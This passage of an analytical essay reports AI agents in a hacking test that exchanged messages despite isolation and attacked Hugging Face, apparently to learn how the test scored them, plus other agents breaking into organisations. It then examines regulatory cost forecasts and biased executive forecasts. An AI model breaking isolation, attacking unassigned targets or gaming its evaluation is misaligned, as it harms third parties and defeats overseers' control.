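Readers can learn from the attack Amodei cited without trusting him. The victim, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed it on 16 July 2026. OpenAI did not work out until four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI is very unlikely to have let the victim announce the attack first if it had planned to use it to advertise its models' power.

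An investigation that METR published in August found that about 1,200 agents in a test of hacking skills had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test scored them. METR has an interest in showing that AI companies need outside investigators, but OpenAI and Redwood Research published reports on the same day, and OpenAI had good reason to dispute an exaggerated account. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its own models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests.

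These incidents should raise anyone's estimate of the chance that AI agents will do serious harm that nobody asked for. Even someone who had dismissed every warning from an AI company as marketing would have to explain them, though the explanation could be partly mundane. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they attacked Hugging Face, so the attack is less surprising than if they had been answering customers' emails. Better isolation might also have stopped them. Alberto leaves open whether the summer's hacks came from uncontrollable technology or ordinary negligence.

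The companies also had reasons to say as little as possible about incidents. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident at any leading AI company could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring "sweeping regulatory responses", according to People Matters' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Amodei nevertheless drew attention to OpenAI's incident and told all companies to act as if it had happened to them. That helped his case for regulation and embarrassed a rival, but he mentioned Anthropic's incidents in the same passage.

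Amodei's forecast goes well beyond the evidence. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers. The Hugging Face attack shows that agents may act together against targets nobody gave them, but it doesn't show how fast their abilities will grow. Judging that requires evidence from people who don't benefit from Amodei's plan. The forecast period ends in September 2027, but a year without a takeover won't prove him wrong, because he wrote only that such a group "could be capable" of one.

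## How accurate are industry forecasts of what regulation will cost?

Opponents of a new law usually predict that it will be expensive. These forecasts are easier to score than a forecast of an AI catastrophe, because researchers can add up what companies spend to comply once the law takes effect. Economists call an estimate made before a rule takes effect *ex ante* and a measurement made afterwards *ex post*. A company knows its own costs better than a regulator does, and it gains from a high estimate if that persuades the regulator to weaken the rule.

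### The record outside AI

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared the estimated and actual costs of 25 environmental and workplace safety rules. The estimates were too high for 12 rules, too low for 6 and about right for the other 7. Most of them came from regulators, not industry. Regulators have little reason to exaggerate the cost of their own rules, so strategic misreporting can't explain all of the overestimation. It may still explain some, because regulators get much of their data from the companies they regulate.

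Many of the overestimates arose because rules cut pollution by less than expected. If 100 factories are supposed to install a filter and only 70 do, the rule costs less than forecast but also removes less pollution, so the overestimate doesn't show that the rule was a bargain.

The best-known industry overestimate concerns sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. A 1990 law capped what American power stations could emit and let them trade permits, each worth one ton. During the debate, industry projected permit prices of up to $1,500, and government analysts expected about $500 to $750. In the mid-1990s permits sold for roughly $70 to $150. Part of the gap arose because the high forecasts were for stricter limits that began in 2000. Railway deregulation had also made low-sulphur coal cheaper to transport, which would have reduced emissions even without the law. The accuracy of industry's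 forecast also depends on the date used for comparison, since the price briefly passed $1,500 in late 2005, when power companies expected tighter limits.

Supporters of regulation sometimes overstate this record. The Smart Prosperity Institute (2018), a Canadian think tank that favours environmental policy, writes that forecast costs have sometimes been double the actual costs and sometimes ten times as high. A legislator can't tell from this what to expect from the next rule. The evidence is also thin. In *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021) could draw on peer-reviewed studies of only 13 major US Environmental Protection Agency rules. They also note that official reviews of old rules rarely compare costs and benefits after the fact.

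Two common summaries of the evidence can show a bias where there is none. The first is the average ratio of forecast to actual cost. If regulators forecast $100 million for each of two rules, and the rules cost $50 million and $200 million, the ratios are 2 and 0.5. These average 1.25, so the forecasts look 25% too high, even though the rules cost $250 million in total against a forecast of $200 million. The second is the share of forecasts that were too high. If a rule has an 80% chance of costing $50 million and a 20% chance of costing $300 million, its expected cost is $100 million. A regulator who always forecasts $100 million for such rules will overestimate the cost of four in five, even though the forecasts are exactly right on average.

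### Why costs fall, and what the measurements miss

Companies find cheaper ways to comply once they have to, and an estimate can't include methods that haven't been invented yet. Governments also soften rules after publishing the estimate. California's privacy regulator expected its draft rules on automated decisions to cost businesses about $835 million in the first year. After companies objected, it narrowed the rules, and CalMatters reported in 2025 that the agency's estimate had dropped to $143 million. Low costs under the final rules would not show that the first estimate was wrong, because it was for broader rules. Companies' warnings about costs may even have led the regulator to narrow the rules, which would make those warnings look exaggerated later.

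Companies complain when a regulator's cost estimate is too low but have no reason to when it is too high. Corrections therefore tend to raise estimates, and the errors left in the final version are mostly overestimates.

Ex post studies also miss some costs. They usually measure what surviving companies spent on filters, lawyers and paperwork, but leave out the companies nobody founded and the products nobody launched because of the rule. For software these may be the largest costs, and the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, provides the best evidence that they can be real.

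*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) covers 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps left the store after GDPR took effect in May 2018, and the number of new ones fell by half. Many of the apps that left had few users. The missing new apps matter more, because some might have become popular and nobody can know in advance which. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compares European technology companies with American ones. European companies got 17.6% fewer venture deals a week than would otherwise be expected, and the average deal was 39.6% smaller.

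Neither result is a full account of the law's effects. Some of the investment may only have been delayed, there is no clean comparison group for apps sold worldwide, and neither study estimates the value of privacy. But officials had not forecast effects like these. According to Voss (2022), a paper published by a German member of the European Parliament, the Commission's impact assessment for the GDPR did not quantify compliance costs. It estimated only what businesses would save by dealing with one set of rules, about €2.3 billion a year.

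### The €31 billion AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. That summer the Center for Data Innovation forecast that it would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%. The Center belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank that Tech Monitor describes as pro-industry and whose supporters include large technology companies. Mueller, who wrote the forecast, said in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* that it started from the Commission's own assessment.

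The numbers came from the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which the Brussels think tank CEPS and two partners carried out for the European Commission. They took a hypothetical average AI system worth €170,000 and added up the cost of meeting five requirements, on training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy. The total was €29,277 a year, or 17% of the system's value. The higher of their two market forecasts put European investment in AI at about €182 billion between 2021 and 2025, and 17% of that is €31 billion.

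CEPS replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had probably done this multiplication, and that it was wrong for two reasons. The main duties apply only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed were 10% of the total. Companies also already do some of what the law requires, such as checking that their systems are accurate, so the law adds less than the full 17%.

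| Assumptions | Cost to the EU, 2021–25 |
|---|---|
| All AI systems covered, nothing deducted for usual practice | €31.3 billion |
| All systems covered, usual practice deducted | €24.2 billion |
| 35% of systems covered, nothing deducted | €11.0 billion |
| 10% covered, usual practice deducted | €2.4 billion |
| The same, with the lower market forecast | €1.0 billion |

Nearly all of the gap between €31 billion and €2.4 billion comes from the share of AI systems assumed to be covered, which was 100% in Mueller's headline forecast and 10% in the study. Mueller told Tech Monitor that the 10% was arbitrary and that high-risk sectors make up 35% of the European economy. He has a fair point about the 10%, since the study says that the true share is unknown. But the 35% doesn't support his forecast, because that coverage gives €11 billion even with nothing deducted. It is also too broad, because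 the proposal didn't treat every system in those sectors as high-risk. In education, for example, it included systems that assessed students or decided who was admitted, but not those that drew up the timetable. Mueller later said, rightly, in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) that the debate "rests on what fraction of AI systems will be deemed high risk".

Mueller's figure for small companies was closer to its source. He wrote that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS had estimated €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system from scratch and get the product assessed, plus €71,400 a year to stay compliant. The estimate came from an expert on medical devices who had a company of 100 employees in mind. The Commission called this scenario a "truly exceptional case" because most such companies already have a quality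 system. Mueller answered that this would favour established companies over new ones. His objection is reasonable, and an average cost doesn't show that difference.

The Commission had paid for the CEPS study and wanted the law to pass, so its use of the figures deserves the same suspicion. Its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) put the total cost of compliance at €100 million to €500 million by 2025, or at most 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI, with perhaps another 2–5% for verification. The CEPS figure, after deducting usual practice, was 11% in 2025. *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* (Haataja and Bryson, 2021) points out that the Commission left out some of the study's categories of cost. The study's estimate may also have been too low, because it priced labour at €32 an hour, which most of the experts at its workshop thought was too little for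 AI specialists. Doubling the wage would raise the annual cost per system from €29,277 to about €53,000. If the experts were right, that is a serious error, though much smaller than the tenfold effect of coverage.

Nobody can check either forecast against actual costs in the years it covered. The CEPS calculation assumed that the law would take effect in 2022, but the duties for high-risk systems did not apply in any of the years it covered. The EU has since postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The trade association DIGITALEUROPE now estimates that the Act costs €3.3 billion a year, as The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* reports. That is less than a third of the €10.9 billion that Mueller forecast for 2025 and several times what the Commission forecast. The Commission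 has conceded that late standards and guidance risk "significantly increasing the compliance costs", which its 2021 calculation did not account for.

### Forecasts about American state laws

The dispute over the AI Act was about measured quantities, but several of the best-known forecasts about American state laws assume the harm and then calculate its consequences.

Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems in May 2024. The Common Sense Institute (2025), a free-enterprise think tank in the state, said the law would reduce employment by roughly 40,000 jobs and output by nearly $7 billion in 2030. It calculated these figures with an economic model, assuming a 1% increase in production costs in six industries to show what even a "minimal cost burden" would do. It had not estimated how much the law would raise costs.

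Three months later, Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, presented that assumption as a finding, saying the institute "projects a 1% decline in productivity" in Colorado. They applied the 1% to the whole country and forecast a loss of up to 713,000 jobs. The two forecasts are inconsistent, because Colorado has less than 2% of the American economy, but the 40,000 jobs it was forecast to lose would be almost 6% of the national loss.

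The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, also began with 1%. It assumed that strict AI rules, which Florida had not passed, would make the state's businesses 1% less efficient and would also make individual workers less productive, especially well-paid ones. Its model then estimated that Florida would lose $38 billion a year and 54,000 jobs. These models can show how a 1% loss would spread through an economy, but they assume the size of the loss, and the dispute is over whether it would be 1%, 0.01% or nothing.

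The largest number came from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which published *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) in November 2025, while Congress was considering preemption. According to CFO Dive, the association lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google. It expected $39 billion of the $600 billion to come from cheaper government contracts and $561 billion from higher tax receipts.

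To get the $561 billion, the association took an estimate from Penn Wharton, a university budget research group, that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035, and credited the entire increase to preemption. This assumes that AI would add nothing to the American economy for ten years if states could regulate it. If state laws would prevent a tenth of AI's contribution, the tax gain would be $56 billion. The association called its estimate conservative because Penn Wharton's was the lowest of the four forecasts it considered, but crediting the whole increase to preemption affects the result much more than the choice of forecast. The association also left out any harm that state laws prevent. Critics of a moratorium that failed in 2025 had mentioned facial recognition in schools and algorithms used in hiring, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*.

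Six months earlier, *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), by the same economist, had put the gain at up to $269 billion. Between the two versions, the estimated saving on contracts fell from $65 billion to $39 billion, and the estimated tax gain rose from $204 billion to $561 billion. The estimates changed because he had switched to a different forecast of AI's effect on the economy. State laws had not changed enough to explain the difference.

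The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* cites an estimate that differing state privacy laws would cost $98 billion to $112 billion a year. ITIF produced that estimate in 2022 for a future in which all 50 states had their own privacy law. About 20 states had passed a broad one by the end of 2025, so researchers could already compare the forecast with what companies spend.

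### What can already be checked

Most predictions about California's SB 1047, such as OpenAI's August 2024 warning that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave the state, can never be tested because the governor vetoed the bill. Its replacement, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Collin McCune, who handles government affairs for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, said SB 53 risked squeezing out startups. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies with the heaviest duties under the law, are still in San Francisco and kept releasing models throughout 2026, so the law has not driven away the developers it affects most. The effect on startups is harder to judge. The heaviest duties don't apply to them, but a study done after the law took effect could miss companies that were never founded, and no company seems to have published what it spends on compliance.

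New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. S&P Global reports that Engine, an advocacy group for startups, expects the law's audit and transparency requirements to make it harder for startups to build products. Since the final law covers only large developers, with a revenue threshold of $500 million, the harm would have to reach startups indirectly, for example if developers raised prices or withheld models from customers in New York. Both would be easy to observe in 2027. *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026), a commentary in Fortune, warns that innovation stops when compliance costs exceed a company's development budget. The RAISE Act is unlikely to have that effect directly because of its revenue threshold, but a dozen laws without a threshold might.

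In Colorado, opponents say that the damage has already happened. An opinion article in The Colorado Sun, *Colorado's AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026), cites a report in which the foundation of the state's chamber of commerce says that the law helped start an exodus of technology companies. The article also puts the number of jobs at risk at 30,000, down from an earlier estimate of 40,000. Legislators had delayed the law's start until 30 June 2026, so any company that left before then was reacting to costs it expected rather than costs it had paid, and some companies may have based their expectations on the forecasts. Technology companies were also cutting jobs elsewhere, so researchers would have to compare Colorado with similar states that passed no such law to test the claim.

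The Chamber of Commerce also exaggerated how many businesses are affected. Crenshaw and Richards wrote that California's new privacy rules would cost small businesses there nearly $16,000 a year, and raised the same concern about 29.2 million small businesses in other states and "a local coffee shop owner". According to the state's official assessment, its privacy act covers 52,326 businesses. The act generally exempts companies with revenue below about $26 million unless they handle a great deal of personal data, which few coffee shops do.

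### Low forecasts and large promised benefits

Official estimates can be too low as well. California's economists assumed that a business would need 120 hours to assess the privacy risks of its data processing, at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) sensibly objects that small companies would have to hire consultants, who charge almost three times as much. Rinehart, who works at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, also prompted three chatbots to answer as compliance officers. Two gave estimates of 400 to 580 hours and the third gave 90 to 250. He treats this as a "gut check", but the estimates can't be based on experience of a rule that nobody has yet had to follow, and they may repeat complaints that businesses have published.

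He also uses the state's numbers to put the ten-year cost of the risk assessments at $4 billion to $7 billion. The state expected them to cost about $207 million in the first year and at most $62 million in each later year, or less than $800 million over ten years. Its numbers don't seem to account for the rest.

Rinehart cites better evidence that officials are careless. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 official estimates of the paperwork that rules would create. One was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Such large errors in both directions suggest weak methods more than a consistent attempt to understate the burden.

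Regulators have a clearer motive to exaggerate benefits, and their record on benefits resembles their record on costs. Resources for the Future, where Harrington and colleagues worked, later reviewed the benefits of 22 rules or parts of rules. According to the Cato Institute's *Presume Much*, regulators had overestimated benefits by 25% or more in 10 cases, been fairly accurate in 6 and underestimated benefits in 6. Cato is a libertarian think tank critical of regulation, but it did not do the counting itself.

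The AI Act has no benefit forecast that can be checked against outcomes. In its summary, the Commission says that the law will protect rights, create legal certainty and increase customers' trust, but it doesn't quantify any of these benefits. It also argues that small companies will gain more from public trust than large ones because they lack a famous brand. Mueller told Tech Monitor there was no evidence that a lack of trust was holding European AI companies back. The Commission could have responded by forecasting, for example, how many more businesses would adopt AI by 2030 with the law than without it. Mueller badly misread the source of his €31 billion figure, but the mistake was easy to find because he had published a number.

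## Can sincere motivated belief be told apart from deliberate misreporting?

Mueller's forecast for the AI Act erred in the direction that suited his think tank's corporate supporters, but he may have believed it. The error alone can't show whether he did. That requires evidence of what he believed when there was nobody to persuade. Experimenters can get such evidence by paying people for accurate private answers. Everyone else has to look for it in old writings, internal documents and remarks to other audiences.

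### How honest forecasters become biased

A motivated belief often starts with uneven scrutiny of the evidence. An executive who hopes for AGI by 2028 might spend a week looking for flaws in a discouraging test result and accept an encouraging one in five minutes. She reports all her conclusions honestly, but she has rejected a larger share of the discouraging results than of the encouraging ones.

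Motivated belief need not involve money. *Forecasting in a Polarized World* found that stock analysts whose politics differed from those of a company's chief executive forecast its earnings roughly 9–10% lower. Democratic and Republican analysts covered very similar companies, so differences in industry don't explain the gap. The analysts had no obvious reason to misreport, and sincere distrust of the executive seems the more likely cause.

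The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves partly because it helps them deceive others. Someone who believes her own exaggeration has nothing to hide, so she shows fewer signs of lying.

Selection can bias forecasts without any self-deception. Suppose 30 equally careful researchers estimate when AGI will arrive, and their answers run from 2026 to 2055, one for each year. The average is about 2040, which turns out to be right. The five who expect AGI by 2030 start companies. Their forecasts average 2028, about 12 years too early, although none of them has lied or wanted a particular answer. They should have allowed for being the most optimistic of the 30, but people seldom know how their forecasts compare with others'.

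### Experiments on people about to persuade

Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested Trivers's idea in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019). They gave 288 people in Munich an intelligence test and divided them into anonymous groups of four. They then told half the participants that they could earn €15 later by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. Everyone privately estimated their chance of being in the top two of their group and was paid in a way that rewarded stating their true belief.

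Half of the participants were necessarily in the top two, so accurate estimates of their chances of being there would have averaged 50%. Participants who didn't know about the later persuasion task averaged 57.8%, and those preparing to persuade averaged 62.0%. That difference was barely significant, and was not significant when one very unconfident participant was excluded. The result was clearer in a second experiment with 400 people, where those who didn't know about the task averaged 54.4% and those preparing to persuade averaged 60.8%.

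Confidence also made persuaders more convincing. Before the interviews, each persuader saw a ball whose colour had a 75% chance of correctly indicating their performance. Because the errors were random, some persuaders became more confident than equally good performers through luck alone. Each extra percentage point of private confidence raised the interviewers' estimate of a persuader by about 0.3 points, even though persuaders could say only one sentence and interviewers were paid for judging correctly. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) also found that people became overconfident when they expected to persuade others. When these people could gather information about their own performance, they searched in ways that were more likely to bring good news.

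People may be unusually biased about their own intelligence. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied beliefs about public questions instead. They surveyed 473 people at four international debating competitions, where organisers randomly assign debaters to argue for or against a motion. After 15 minutes of preparation, just before speaking, debaters privately gave probabilities for factual claims that would help one side, with a cash prize for accuracy. For example, those debating whether to regret freedom of movement in the European Union judged a claim about how many British people thought open borders did their country more harm than good.

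Debaters arguing for a motion gave the facts that favoured it a probability 7.2 percentage points higher than their opponents did. They were also 5.9 points more confident that their side would win the same debate in other rooms, though they were hardly more generous to a charity aligned with their side. Both gaps were about the same size after an hour of hearing the other side's arguments. At two of the competitions, Schwardmann and colleagues offered some debaters €50 for accuracy and others €5, and the larger prize did not measurably reduce the bias about facts. More experienced debaters were less biased about facts, but just as biased about who would win.

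Random assignment rules out selection, and private answers with a prize for accuracy make deliberate misreporting unlikely. These debaters apparently persuaded themselves in 15 minutes. But the 7.2-point gap is between two opposed sides, so each side moved only about 3.6 points from neutral. If a neutral person gave AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2030, that shift would raise it to about 34%, too little to explain a 20-year gap between executives and surveyed experts. Executives make their case for years, so their beliefs may shift much further, but nobody seems to have measured this.

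### Tests outside the laboratory

Nobody can assign a chief executive to a company at random, so outsiders have to rely on comparisons like these.

| Comparison | What would suggest misreporting | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Private and public statements | The speaker gives colleagues a less convenient forecast | Private messages may also be meant to persuade |
| Statements to different audiences | Each audience hears what suits the speaker | The audiences may have asked different questions |
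| The forecast and the speaker's own money | The speaker invests as if the forecast were false | Investment depends on payoffs as well as dates |
| Views before and after the stake arose | The forecast moves in the speaker's favour | New evidence may have appeared at the same time |
| Views before and after the stake changed | The forecast follows the interest | Sincere beliefs can follow interests too |

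The debaters give reason for caution about the last row of the table, because their beliefs changed within minutes after they were given a side to defend. Consistency is also poor evidence of accuracy. A thoroughly self-deceived forecaster would pass every test in the table, and so would the founders who expected AGI by 2030.

### Analysts who gave two answers

Stock analysts publish both a recommendation to buy or sell a company's shares and a forecast of its earnings. The company's managers want a "buy" recommendation, but shortly before they announce earnings they also want a forecast low enough to beat. *Do Security Analysts Speak In Two Tongues?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2009; published 2014) used this conflict to separate sincere from strategic optimism.

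An analyst who sincerely overrates a company should be too optimistic in both the share recommendation and the earnings forecast. One who wants to please the company's managers might recommend the shares warmly but forecast low earnings. Small investors would be unlikely to notice. Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that they took recommendations at face value and tended to buy after any change in an earnings forecast, up or down. Large investors allowed for the inflated recommendations.

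The data covered nearly 2,500 companies between 1994 and 2002. Among analysts whose banks had underwritten a company's shares, those with the most favourable recommendations made the lowest earnings forecasts. Other analysts showed no such pattern. An analyst might sincerely think that a share is cheap and that this year's earnings will be poor, but analysts with no underwriting tie should hold that combination of views about as often.

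Credulity is harder to exclude. Analysts close to a company might sincerely accept both its managers' enthusiasm and their deliberately low earnings guidance, in which case the managers would be the ones acting strategically. Malmendier and Shanthikumar regard the negative relationship between analysts' two opinions as unambiguous evidence of strategy. They are more cautious about the opposite result, because analysts whose two opinions agree may still be distorting both. It is less certain how common the behaviour was. Even among analysts without an underwriting tie, the estimated share who distorted strategically ranged from 44% to 76%, depending on the measure.

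The same analysts tended to do this repeatedly, so investors could learn whom to distrust. *The cost of speaking in two tongues* (Li and Xing, 2019) found that these analysts made less accurate forecasts for the companies concerned but were more likely to keep their jobs or avoid demotion.

AI companies that sell shares to the public will allow a similar comparison. Suppose an executive tells journalists that AI will take over most office work within two years, but tells shareholders to expect ordinary revenue growth over that period. Slow adoption or cautious lawyers might explain the difference, but analysts could at least ask the executive about it.

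### ExxonMobil's two sets of statements

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared what the company's scientists forecast with what its executives told the public. The scientists' 16 temperature projections came from seven internal memos and five published papers, all dated between 1977 and 2003. Depending on the method, between 63% and 83% of the projections were consistent with later temperatures. The average projection was 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as in independent academic and government work.

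The executives sounded much less certain than the company's scientists, who had expected since the early 1980s that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years (also reported in Wanna, 2023). In 2000 Lee Raymond, then chief executive, wrote that scientists didn't understand the climate well enough to make "reasonable predictions". In a 2005 television interview he brought up sunspots and the wobble of the Earth. His successor, Rex Tillerson, was still stressing uncertainty about the main causes of climate change in 2013.

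ExxonMobil replied that people who say "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions. It quoted a New York judge who had ruled in its favour in 2019 and praised its staff as rigorous. That case was about what the company had told investors about the future costs of climate regulation, so the ruling doesn't address the comparison with its public statements on climate science. Vijay Swarup, a company executive, had made a better objection to an earlier study by Supran and Oreskes when he complained that it treated Exxon and Mobil as one company, though they were separate until 1999. But Raymond's and Tillerson's statements came after the merger.

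The comparison is stronger evidence against the company than against either man. Exxon gave many of its managers a 1982 briefing that included one of the projections, but that doesn't establish what Raymond believed 18 years later. He may have convinced himself that the models were unreliable. The memos are also old, though company scientists published further projections in 2003, between two of Raymond's statements. Five of the documents were published papers, so the company can hardly have been trying to hide all of its research.

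Supran and Oreskes have interests of their own. Supran and colleagues disclose that both have contributed expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns urging investors to sell oil shares. In PIK's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), a press release from the institute where Rahmstorf works, Supran called the paper "the nail-in-the-coffin" of the company's defence. Readers can check the main point themselves, since the projections and the executives' statements are public.

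### What AI leaders said before and in private

Nobody outside the AI companies has an archive like Exxon's. Some founders wrote about AI before they had much to sell, as Altman and Amodei did about its dangers. For timelines, the best example is probably Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010. In 2011 he gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, and in 2023, long after Google had bought the company, he gave the same date. He says he first arrived at it around 2001. If he remembers correctly, DeepMind can't have caused his belief, though the belief could still be wrong and may well have led him to co-found the company.

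Some critics also appear sincere by this test. Marcus was writing about the weaknesses of neural networks in 2001, long before he sold a newsletter.

Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission made many private messages public. In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that someone other than Google should do it first. The email is consistent with what Altman had published three months earlier. But he wanted the support of a rich man who was known to fear AI, so he had a reason to sound worried in private too.

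Other documents show gaps between public and private statements, though not about timelines. OpenAI launched in December 2015 as a laboratory that said it would share its work. A few weeks later its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk and others that it should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything was right for now partly "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup". A private journal is about the best evidence of belief, because its writer has no one else to persuade. In 2017 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote in his that if they professed commitment to the nonprofit and changed its structure three months later, "it was a lie". OpenAI says Musk's lawyers took the journal out of context.

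Sutskever also testified in October 2025 that he had sent OpenAI's directors a memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. If Sutskever's accusation was right, listeners should trust Altman's statements less in general, but they still wouldn't know whether Altman believes any particular forecast. None of these documents shows an executive giving colleagues a later date for AGI than he gave the public. This counts only slightly in the executives' favour, because the lawsuit was about OpenAI's structure and the lawyers had little reason to look for such a discrepancy.

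Former employees can describe what leaders say inside a company. When Daniel Kokotajlo, now at the AI Futures Project, left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth, although OpenAI later dropped the threat and he kept them. Soon afterwards he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2027. His refusal is strong evidence that he believed his warnings.

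It is weaker evidence of what his former bosses believe. Employees who resign in protest, including the Anthropic researcher who left in September 2026, usually accuse company leaders of recklessness, not of secretly thinking that AGI is decades away. If Altman did think so, an angry former colleague would have good reason to reveal it. But most people who quit over the danger expect AGI soon, and someone who concluded that it was all hype might just take another job.

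### What the companies' spending shows

Anthropic's huge planned spending on data centres and chips is good evidence that its leaders expect AI to make a lot of money, but it doesn't prove that they believe their timelines. Suppose a data centre costs $50 billion, lasts five years and would earn $15 billion a year, after running costs, from ordinary chatbots and coding tools. It would be worth building whether its owner expected AGI in 2028 or in 2045.

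Investors' money is even weaker evidence. An investor who would multiply her money by 20 if AGI came soon, and lose all of it otherwise, needs only a 5% chance of AGI coming soon to break even on average. She may also be relying on the executives' forecasts, in which case her investment adds no independent support for those forecasts.

Cautious spending doesn't prove insincerity either, because someone can think a date likely and still refuse to risk bankruptcy on it. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he expected extremely capable AI within a few years. He added that a company that bought enough computing power for the fastest growth he could imagine might go bankrupt if the revenue came a year late.

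Choices that make sense only if the forecast date is right would be more revealing. A company that really expects AI to do nearly all programming within a year has little reason to put junior programmers through a three-year training scheme. Researchers could compare companies' hiring plans and long leases with their executives' forecasts at the time.

### Blame, law and the listener

A person who knowingly gives a false forecast has wronged the audience in a way that a sincere optimist has not. American securities law makes a similar distinction. Under a 1995 statute, investors who sue over a listed company's forecast generally must prove that the speaker actually knew it was false. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it proves wrong, although a speaker may still be liable for leaving out facts about the opinion's basis.

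Rules like these give executives a reason not to find out whether their forecasts are realistic. A chief executive who never asks her engineers for their estimates can sincerely believe an early date, and it would be hard to prove in court that she knew better. She is still to blame for not asking. The participants in Soldà and colleagues' study also chose where to look, and they tended to look where the news would be good.

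Someone who only wants to know when a product will arrive often doesn't need to tell motivated belief from deliberate misreporting. If an executive's products have taken three times as long as he forecast, a listener should take his next forecast of two years to mean about six, whether he is lying or believes it.

Once a lying executive learns that others are correcting his forecasts for bias, he can cancel the correction by exaggerating more, as in Crawford and Sobel's model. A sincere optimist will go on saying what he believes, so the same correction will keep working. Internal forecasts help only against the liar, because a sincere optimist's internal forecasts share his bias. Uber's internal plans for self-driving cars in 2016, for example, would have badly misled anyone who obtained them.

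## How should a forecast from a biased source be corrected?

To correct a forecast for its speaker's bias, a listener needs some idea of how often the speaker would make the same forecast if it were false. The *likelihood ratio* expresses this as the chance of hearing a statement if it is true, divided by the chance of hearing it if it is false.

The interested expert described earlier says "soon" in 95% of cases when it is true and 80% when it is false, so her saying it has a likelihood ratio of 95/80, or about 1.19. A listener who starts out 20% confident has odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying those odds by the ratio gives about 0.30, which is a confidence of about 23%. If she doesn't say "soon", the ratio is 5/20 and his confidence drops to about 6%, so he learns much more than when she does say it.

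### Statements against interest

A *statement against interest* is a claim that harms its speaker's interests if people believe it. Suppose a commentator who makes a living from scepticism about AI says "soon" in 40% of the cases where it is true and 5% of the cases where it is false. The commentator is then eight times as likely to say "soon" when it is true as when it is false, so a listener who was 20% confident should become 67% confident on hearing it.

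This calculation goes wrong if the listener has misjudged the speaker's interest. A warning from an AI company may advertise a powerful product, even though it looks like a statement against interest. If the company would issue the warning in 40% of the cases where the danger is real and 20% of the cases where it isn't, the ratio is only 2, and the listener should raise a 20% estimate of the danger to 33%.

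A sceptic's forecast of "soon" can also mislead if somebody went looking for it. If 50 sceptics each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly saying "soon", there is a 92% chance that at least one will. A company that wants to write "even the critics now admit it" can therefore nearly always find a critic to quote.

### Correcting a date

Timelines are usually dates or numbers of years, and for these a simple model is

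report = truth + bias + noise.

Bias is an error that the speaker makes in the same direction every time, while noise varies from one forecast to the next. In this invented example, a listener expects AI to reach some milestone in 12 years, with a standard deviation of 6 years (roughly a two-thirds chance that it will take between 6 and 18 years). An executive says 3 years. The listener expects executives' forecasts to be 4 years too early, but he isn't sure of the size of this bias, so he gives it a standard deviation of 3 years. The noise has a standard deviation of 4 years.

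He first removes the expected bias, which turns 3 years into 7. The variance of that figure is 3² + 4² = 25, and the variance of his own estimate is 6² = 36. The 7 therefore gets a weight of 36/(36 + 25), or 0.59:

0.59 × 7 + 0.41 × 12 = about 9 years.

The standard deviation of his new estimate is 3.8 years. If he had treated the report as unbiased, his estimate would have been 5.8 years, more than 3 years too low. If he had ignored the executive, it would have stayed at 12 years, almost as far above 9.

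The less certain he is about the size of the bias, the less the forecast should change his estimate. If the standard deviation of the bias were 8 years instead of 3, his estimate would be 10.4 years.

### Why ten executives may add little

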